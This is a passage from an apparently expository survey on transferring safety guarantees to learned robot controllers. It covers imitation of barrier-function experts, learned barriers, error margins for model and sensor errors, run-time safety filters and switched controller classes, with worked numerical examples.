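The paper proves that noise moves the model's state only a finite distance from its noise-free path within a finite time, and that the new loss reduces to the ordinary Taylor series loss when there is no uncertainty. Neither result establishes that the trained controller is safe. A penalty discourages violations but does not exclude them, since training may allow some in exchange for closer imitation. It also covers only one step ahead from the expert's states. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan choose ρ by experiment because its proper value depends on the controller, which they have not yet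 trained.

They simulated a drone with 12 state components whose expert flies in a circle of radius 0.8. The safe region requires both horizontal coordinates to be at most 0.8, so the circle touches its edge at two points. Even with no disturbances, a learned controller without the safety term crossed these limits. The adaptive controller brought the drone closer to the circle but did not prevent the violations. With the safety term, the drone followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the limits. It avoided the unsafe region by departing from the expert's path, so closeness to the expert cannot explain its safety.

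### Learning slopes from recordings

Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, consider Taylor series imitation promising but too complicated in practice. Their method needs only recorded states and actions. If the expert moves from state x to x′ while its action changes from u to u′, the loss is

‖k_θ(x) − u‖² + ‖∂k_θ(x)·(x′ − x) − (u′ − u)‖².

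The second term compares the change in action that the network's slope predicts with the recorded change. Computing it does not require the full Jacobian, and in one comparison it increased training time by about a sixth.

However, this term constrains the slope only in the direction of motion, so recordings of a car driving straight along the middle of a lane still don't show how to react to a sideways deviation. Taylor series imitation would learn that reaction from the expert's other partial derivatives. The method of Cheng and colleagues doesn't use them, so the exponential lower bounds still apply to it.

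Their theorems agree with this. The first limits the imitation error on the expert's trajectory at time t to the initial error plus t times the largest mismatch in the rate of change of the action. The second limits the gap between the trajectories to

(A/β)(e^(βt) − 1) · (largest imitation error on the expert's trajectory),

where A and β are constants. (This β is a number, not the function in the stability definition.) If β is positive, the factor grows exponentially. For β = 1 and t = 10, it is about 22,000·A. The new loss term can reduce the error that this factor multiplies, but not the factor itself.

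The method nevertheless improved imitation considerably when data were scarce. Cheng and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 recorded steps from simulated robots and scored them on a scale where about 100 matches the expert. A flow policy gradually transforms random noise into an action.

| Robot | Ordinary network | With the new term | Flow policy | With the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21.5 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 97.2 |
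| HalfCheetah | 2.4 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.9 |
| Walker2d | 26.7 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 91.5 |

A walking robot's state moves in many directions during a stride, so its recordings may be more informative than those of a car on a straight road. The gains vary, however, and on HalfCheetah the learned controller still scored far below the expert. The scores also measure task progress, so they do not measure how often a controller would violate a safety limit.

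A related reinforcement learning test compared the full method with LipsNet, which limits the network's Lipschitz constant through its architecture. LipsNet left the average score unchanged at 14.7, while the full method raised it to 45.8. Limiting the Lipschitz constant helps satisfy the barrier theorem, but it did not improve the controller in this test.

### A moving tube compared with a fixed set

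The closeness argument is also a forward invariance argument, but it uses a moving set, which at each moment contains all states within ρ of the expert's current state. On the edge of this set, contraction shrinks the distance to the expert's state at a rate of at least λρ, while the imitation error can increase it at a rate of at most Gε. If λρ ≥ Gε, the learned system's state cannot leave the set, by the same reasoning as in Nagumo's theorem. The barrier argument needs inward motion only at the edge of the safe set, which is fixed.

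The two arguments therefore require accurate imitation in different places. Suppose a car must keep its offset y from the lane's center between −0.5 and 0.5. Under the expert's control, dy/dt = −y, and the car starts at y = 0.

| What the engineer knows about the imitation error | Guarantee from closeness | Guarantee from the lane's edges |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 everywhere | \|y\| ≤ 0.05 | \|y\| ≤ 0.5 |
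| At most 0.05 for \|y\| ≤ 0.05, unknown elsewhere | \|y\| ≤ 0.05 | None |
| At most 0.4 at the edges, unknown elsewhere | None | \|y\| ≤ 0.5 |

Bounding the distance between the learned and expert trajectories gives a tighter guarantee than the barrier theorem when the expert stays well inside the safe set and corrects deviations quickly. It also doesn't require data from the whole boundary of the safe set. But the guarantee of Taylor series imitation lasts only as long as the demonstrations and covers new starting states only with high probability, while the barrier theorem has neither limitation.

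The fixed set works better when the expert corrects some deviations slowly. Suppose the expert corrects its offset across the road at a rate of 1 per second but its position along the road at only 0.01 per second. An error of 0.05 metres per second across the road causes an offset of at most 0.05 metres, but the same error along the road can put the car 5 metres ahead. A single ρ has to cover both directions, so it would be 5 metres, which is wider than the lane. If the rate along the road is zero, as on the ring-shaped track, the closed loop does not contract, but the car can still stay within the track's edges.

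The same problem affects every expert that repeats a cycle and chooses its actions from the state alone, such as a walking robot with a regular gait. Two copies that start at different points of the cycle never converge. This includes the circling drone of Aboudonia and Hovakimyan if its planner depends only on the state, although their analysis assumes incremental input-to-state stability. An expert that follows a moving target on a fixed schedule can satisfy that assumption, because it speeds up when it is late. Alternatively, an engineer can measure only the distance from the path, provided that the motion toward or away from the path does not depend on the position along it.

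Experts built from barrier functions often fail to meet the assumptions of the closeness argument. In the middle of the safe set they apply the nominal action, which may not bring trajectories together. Their control law has a kink where the safety constraint begins to bind, which violates the smoothness assumption, and an expert that comes to rest on the boundary has no clearance. Tightening the safe set by ρ restores the clearance, but the nominal controller must still make trajectories contract.

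## Uncertain barriers, models and sensors, and the alternative of run-time filters

The transfer theorem assumes a valid barrier function, exact dynamics and observations that depend only on the state. Any of these assumptions can fail on a real machine, even if the network imitates its expert perfectly.

### Learning a barrier from safe demonstrations

An engineer may have recordings of safe behavior but no formula for h. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit h to such recordings for a system with known dynamics. They place a ball of radius ε around every recorded state x_i and call the union of these balls D. A thin layer around D counts as unsafe. Much of it may be harmless, but no recording shows how to act there. They then search for a smooth h that satisfies three conditions:

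1. h(x_i) ≥ γ_s at recorded states some distance inside D.
2. h(z_j) ≤ −γ_u at sampled states z_j in the layer.
3. L_f h(x_i) + L_g h(x_i)u_i ≥ −α(h(x_i)) + γ_d at every recorded state, where u_i is the recorded action.

The third condition is the barrier condition with a margin γ_d. A Lipschitz bound extends it from the recorded states to all of D. For a fixed action u_i, the difference between the two sides of the barrier condition changes with the state at a rate of at most L_q, so it falls by at most L_q·ε within the ball of radius ε around x_i. If γ_d ≥ L_q·ε, u_i therefore satisfies the ordinary barrier condition everywhere in that ball. Similar bounds keep h negative throughout the layer and positive around the inner recorded states.

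The first condition leaves out recorded states near the layer because h can't rise from −γ_u to γ_s immediately. If its slope is at most L_h, the rise takes a distance of at least (γ_s + γ_u)/L_h. A smoother h, with a smaller L_h, therefore gives a smaller safe set.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional system adapted from Kolathaya and Ames's example. The allowed region was x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, but the learned safe set was only a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, around the circles the expert had followed. With ε = 0.017 and γ_d = 0.01, L_q could be at most 0.6. They checked this limit using the slope at each sample, but the theorem requires the steepest slope in the whole ball, which may be larger.

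They also trained barrier networks for two simulated aircraft with six state components in total. One network learned from a predictive controller with a hand-derived barrier, the other from people steering the aircraft in a browser game. Both networks kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested, and at a greater distance than the hand-derived barrier did. They report no check of the theorem's conditions for these networks.

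The recordings must contain actions that lead back from the edge of D. If a recording stops while a car is still moving forward, the last action carries the car out of D, and no h can satisfy the conditions there. The expert's circles avoid this problem because they never end. Robey and colleagues exempt states in which the two aircraft are far apart, because the aircraft can collide only after passing through closer range, where the barrier applies.

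The same recordings could also supply the expert for the transfer theorem. If the third condition uses the margin φ‖L_g h‖² + a + b‖u_i‖ instead of γ_d, the recorded actions satisfy the expert program's constraint at the data points, and the transfer proof uses that constraint only there. The boundary of the learned safe set lies inside D, so every boundary state has a recorded state within ε. A careful driver's recordings still contain little information about the edge of the road, but the learned boundary lies further in, where the driver did make corrections.

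Inconsistent drivers make this harder, because a network with a limited Lipschitz constant cannot match very different actions at nearby states.

### Margins from held-out data

Lipschitz bounds for neural networks are often loose, which makes the margins unnecessarily large. In *CPED-NCBFs*, MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) choose the margins by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out samples to bound a trained model's errors on most new samples. They first train a barrier network with zero margins, then measure how much it violates each condition at held-out states. They take a high quantile of these violations as the new margin and retrain the network with it.

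With high confidence, the violation of each condition is no larger than the quantile for at least a chosen fraction of states. The condition is guaranteed to hold at those states only if the quantile is zero or negative. Retraining changes the network, so the engineer has to test the final version on new states.

In a simulated task with a wheeled robot, MS and colleagues compared this method with fixed margins:

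| Training samples | Unsafe runs, fixed margins | Unsafe runs, conformal margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The method helped most when data were scarce, because the margins then became large and the barrier became conservative. The comparison used 100 trajectories, so the difference in the last row is less than one trajectory.

A guarantee that covers most states can cover far fewer trajectories. Suppose the safe set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the barrier condition fails only between 0.99 and 1. The condition holds at 99% of states, but every trajectory that moves right may leave the set at x = 1. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling whole trajectories in their validation runs.

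### Inferring what the expert avoided

An expert's demonstrations may omit a state because it was dangerous or because the task never led there. Robey and colleagues' method treats the state as unsafe in both cases. Its successor, presented in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021), does the same. It detects the outermost recorded states and labels them unsafe.

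Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, separate the two cases with a reference controller that pursues the same task but ignores safety. If the reference controller would drive straight through a region and the expert goes around it, the region is probably dangerous. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Simulate the reference controller, blocking actions that the current estimate of the unsafe set rules out.
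2. Train a classifier to distinguish the simulated states from the expert's. States that only the simulation visits count as unsafe.
3. Repeat until the estimate settles, then use the classifier to label new simulated states and train a barrier network on them.

The team used each barrier in a filter that corrected the reference controller's actions. The collision rates were as follows:

| Task | Outermost states labeled unsafe | Inverse constraint learning | True labels |
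|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with constant speed | 69.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% |

During training, the algorithm used a shortcut that searches a grid of actions. Without this shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%. The results also depend strongly on the threshold at which the classifier's output counts as unsafe.

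Yang and Sibai build on a proof that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning would identify exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. A trained classifier and barrier network are not guaranteed to do so. If the expert detours for a reason other than safety, such as comfort, the barrier becomes too restrictive. If a hazard lies where neither the expert nor the reference controller goes, the data do not determine whether it is labeled unsafe.

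A learned barrier can replace a hand-derived one in the transfer theorem only if its barrier condition is shown to hold on the whole boundary. Lipschitz bounds and the verification tools of Vertovec and colleagues can show this in principle, but conformal margins and low collision rates are not enough.

### Errors in the model and the state estimate

A valid barrier for the model may fail on the machine. Lindemann and colleagues therefore strengthen the barrier condition. Let f̂ and ĝ be the model of the dynamics and x̂ the estimated state. Let Δ_f, Δ_g and Δ_x limit the errors in f, in g and in the state. An action u is acceptable if

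∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) ≥ −α(h) + ‖∇h‖(Δ_f + Δ_g‖u‖) + (c₁ + c₂‖u‖)Δ_x,

with every function evaluated at x̂. If such an action always exists, h is a robust output control barrier function.

The term with ‖∇h‖ covers model error. An error of size Δ_f in the drift changes dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖Δ_f, and an error in ĝ can change it more when the action is larger. The last term covers the distance between the estimated and true states. Here c₁ and c₂‖u‖ bound how fast the rest of the inequality changes with the state. An action that passes this test at x̂ satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at the true state under the true dynamics. The last term has the same form as the margin a + b‖v‖ in the transfer theorem, with Δ_x in place of the distance to the nearest data point.

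Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. A conventional controller with full knowledge of the state supplied the expert demonstrations. In one version, the barrier-based controller also knew the state exactly, and it collided once on a course that was not in the training data. In the other, an image-recognition network estimated the car's distance from the middle of its path, while the simulator supplied the speed and heading error. Relative to the expert, this version strayed further from its path than the first did.

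The team set Δ_f, Δ_g and Δ_x to 0.1 and chose c₁ = c₂ = 1. These values were assumed, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not certify the car.

### One margin for several errors

Imitation error, model error and state-estimation error all lower dh/dt, so the expert's margin has to cover their sum. The position on a line gives a small budget. Take h = 1 − x, so the expert must move left at x = 1 fast enough to absorb every error. Suppose the real system follows

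dx/dt = w + cu,

where the model assumes w = 0 and c = 1. The learned controller receives an estimated position, and its action changes by at most 2 per unit of position.

| Source of error | Size | Margin it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Position estimate | 0.02, times a slope of 2 | 0.04 |
| Unmodeled drift w | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Actuator 10% too weak | 10% of the remaining command | 0.004 |
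| Total | | 0.134 |

To see that this is enough, suppose the expert commands −0.134 at x = 1. The imitation and position errors can raise the command to −0.044. The weak actuator delivers 90% of that, about −0.04, and the drift cancels it, so the state stops at the edge.

An expert with a margin of 0.10 would stay safe under any one of these errors alone, but together they move its resting point to about 1.034. Tests in a simulator with the exact model and state would include only the imitation error, so half the margin would appear to be unused.

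The network's steepness determines how much margin a position error requires. A barrier program that runs on the estimated position would need a margin of only 0.02 for the same error, because in this example its limit on the action changes by 1 per unit of position.

If a camera-based controller learns directly from images paired with the expert's actions, the imitation error already includes the effect of errors in interpreting the images. The engineer should not count these again as state-estimation error, as long as the camera produces the same kind of images in use as in training.

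### Errors that the input cannot cancel

The quadratic margin φ‖L_g h‖² protects against errors in the input, but it cannot replace the term ‖∇h‖Δ_f, because some model errors act on parts of the state that the input does not directly affect.

Consider a car with sideways position y and heading θ, where steering changes only the heading:

dy/dt = θ + w, dθ/dt = u.

Here w is a sideways drift, for example from a crosswind, and the model assumes that w = 0. For h = 1 − y² − yθ − θ², the boundary state furthest to the right has y ≈ 1.15 and θ ≈ −0.58. L_g h is zero at that state, so steering has no immediate effect on h, and neither an imitation error nor the quadratic margin matters. The car is safe there only because it already points inward and so moves left at a speed of 0.58.

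A rightward drift of more than 0.58 pushes the car out of the safe set whatever φ is. The engineer would have to choose an h that requires a sharper inward heading near the edge.

### When an image depends on more than the state

The transfer theorem treats the learned controller as a function of the state. For a controller that takes camera images as input, this requires that the same state always produces the same image. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the state can be recovered exactly from the observation. For example, they suggest using a sequence of images to recover the car's speed.

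New lighting violates the first assumption. A car's camera records different images at noon and at dusk from the same position, so the controller may output different actions. No Lipschitz constant with respect to the state can bound this difference, because the distance between the states is zero.

The theorem can accommodate lighting if the engineer knows how much it changes the action at any fixed state. Call this limit D. The difference E between the learned controller's action and the expert's recorded action then grows to

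E = Lr + M + D.

In the earlier worked example, E was 0.13 and the theorem guaranteed h ≥ −0.0042. With D = 0.1, E becomes 0.23 and the guarantee weakens to h ≥ −0.0132. Finding D requires images of the boundary under every kind of lighting the car may encounter, which multiplies the amount of data needed. The guarantee does not cover lighting that the engineer did not anticipate.

A dirty lens can cause a worse error, because it may remove information. If mud hides the lane markings, the left and right edges of the lane may produce the same image. Suppose the expert commands 0.5 at one edge and −0.5 at the other. A controller that always outputs the same action for that image will be off by at least 0.5 at one of the edges, however much it is trained. The car needs another sensor, a memory of earlier images or a way to detect the blocked view and stop.

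### Safety in a simplified or latent model

Engineers often train a controller on a simplified model. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how much of a safety guarantee remains when the controller runs on the full system. In their quadrotor example, the simplified model contains only position and velocity and assumes the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full system, a low-level controller tracks the commanded tilt with some error.

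Suppose the tracking error shrinks to a fraction s of its size at each step and grows by b per unit of change in the command. If the policy is safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, the full system is safe over the same period with probability at least

1 − δ − K(e₀ + bD)/(1 − s).

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, D is now the limit on the total change in the commands over the run, and K limits how strongly a tracking error affects the probabilities of the next position and velocity. For δ = 0.01, K = 0.5, s = 0.8, b = 0.1, e₀ = 0.01 and D = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 94%. For D = 4, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A drone that keeps maneuvering therefore eventually loses the guarantee.

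The bound also relies on random noise. When a tracking error shifts the next state slightly, the probability distributions with and without the shift overlap only if noise spreads them out. Under Gaussian noise, halving the noise roughly doubles K, so the bound gets worse as the drone's motion becomes more predictable.

A latent model simplifies the system further. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers z, and another predicts how z changes with the action. This is attractive when a failure is visible in images but hard to define in terms of the state, as Yang and Sibai mention it can be. An engineer can then train a barrier h(z) and prove that h(z) ≥ 0 always holds in the model.

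The proof is about the latent state z. It applies to the physical system only if every dangerous physical state has a z with h(z) < 0 and the barrier's margin covers the prediction errors. Suppose a robot carries a cup of water, and the encoder records the cup's position but not its tilt. A level cup and a tipped one in the same position then have the same z, so the latent state can stay in its invariant set forever while the robot spills the water.

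Comparing predicted and observed z does not reveal this problem, because the tipped cup gives exactly the z that the model predicts. The engineer also has to check the encoder against physical measurements or labeled failures. In the quadrotor example, by contrast, the tracking error is a physical quantity that the drone's sensors can measure.

### Correcting each action at run time

A safety filter passes each of the learned controller's actions through the quadratic program that corrects nominal actions. The guarantee then holds however badly the controller imitates the expert, as long as the program has a solution within the input limits.

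The filter evaluates h, f and g at every step, so it needs a barrier, a model and a state estimate at run time, and there is no longer an accurate expert to compensate for errors in them. In Yang and Sibai's quadrotor task, every method used a filter, but the drone still crashed in 17.1% of runs with the barrier from inverse constraint learning. An overly cautious barrier instead interferes with the task. For the point robot, the barrier from outermost states prevented all collisions, but the robot reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs.

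A filter with a wrong state estimate can make a safe controller unsafe. Suppose a car must keep its offset y from the lane's center between −0.5 and 0.5, and the filter enforces dy/dt ≤ 0.5 − y. Satellite positioning places the car 1.1 units too far to the right. When the car is at the left edge, y = −0.5, the filter uses 0.6 instead, so it enforces dy/dt ≤ −0.1 and forces the car to move left at a speed of at least 0.1. The car leaves the lane even if the learned controller would have kept it inside.

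Lindemann and colleagues' condition protects against such errors if Δ_x is large enough. But a position error of 1.1 is larger than the lane's width, so no action could satisfy the condition at both edges.

### Restricting the choice to safe controllers

Another approach is to give the learner only safe options. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, train a network to choose among feedback controllers from a finite table, each of which stabilizes a simulated quadcopter on its own. The controllers differ in how strongly they react to errors in position, velocity and other quantities. They use reinforcement learning, but the network could also learn to imitate an expert's choices. If every controller in the table keeps the system in the same safe set, a wrong choice can worsen performance but can't take the system out of that set.

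The team compared the trained network with a policy that chose controllers at random. Each policy completed 40 runs, none of them unsafe, and the largest pitch angles were 18 and 19 degrees. The trained network scored about 20% better and switched controllers an average of 27 times per run, compared with 987 for the random policy.

The proof by Tsai and colleagues has a gap, however. It shows that each controller has its own invariant set, but because the network switches between controllers, the proof needs a single set that all of them keep invariant. Switching can make the system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Suppose one controller moves the state from (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and another moves it to (0, 2x₁). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. Alternating between them takes the state from (0, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 4), so it grows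 fourfold every two steps.

The same example contradicts the paper's claim that a ball around the target is invariant whenever the controllers are stable. The first controller moves the state from (0, 1) to (2, 0), outside the ball of radius 1.

The quadcopter may well have a common invariant set, since even constant random switching caused no failure. But forty safe runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7%. To prove that such a set exists, the engineer could look for a function V that decreases under every controller in the table whenever V exceeds some level. A set bounded by a higher level of V would then stay invariant under any sequence of controller choices. The engineer would have to remove from the table any controllers that don't share such a V with the rest.

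### Choosing and combining the methods

| | Transfer from an expert | Run-time filter | Restricted policy class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs while running | Only the observations used in training | State estimate, barrier and model | Whatever the certified controllers need; for the quadcopter, the full state and a model |
| Cost in performance | The expert keeps a margin for errors that may not occur | Corrections when an action violates the condition, plus a margin for estimation error | The best action may be missing from the class |
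| Typical failure | Inaccurate imitation at an unchecked boundary state, or unfamiliar images | Wrong estimate, wrong barrier or no admissible action | No invariant set common to all the choices |

Transferring the expert's guarantee suits a machine that has a camera but no reliable state estimate, provided the engineer can collect data that covers the boundary of the safe set. A run-time filter is better when the state is easy to measure and the learned controller is too large to analyze. Restricting the learner to certified controllers works well when a few of them already perform the task and the learner only has to choose between them, but any new maneuver needs a new certified controller.

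Combining transfer with a filter is worthwhile if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the learned controller uses a camera and the filter uses wheel sensors and a laser scanner. If new lighting makes the network choose unsafe actions, the filter still corrects them. If the scanner fails and the car detects this, it can switch the filter off and rely on the transferred guarantee. A filter that estimates the state from the same camera adds little protection against a dirty lens, because the dirt degrades the input to both.

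The expert's margin also reduces how often the filter intervenes. In the error budget above, a margin of 0.134 is enough for safety at x = 1. A filter that allows for the same model and position errors is stricter, because it must allow for the worst-case error in its position estimate. If it estimates the position as 1.02, it accepts only commands of −0.089 or less. The learned controller's command can exceed the expert's by 0.09, so the expert needs a margin of about 0.18 to prevent unnecessary corrections there. With a smaller margin, the car is still safe, but the filter overrides some safe commands.
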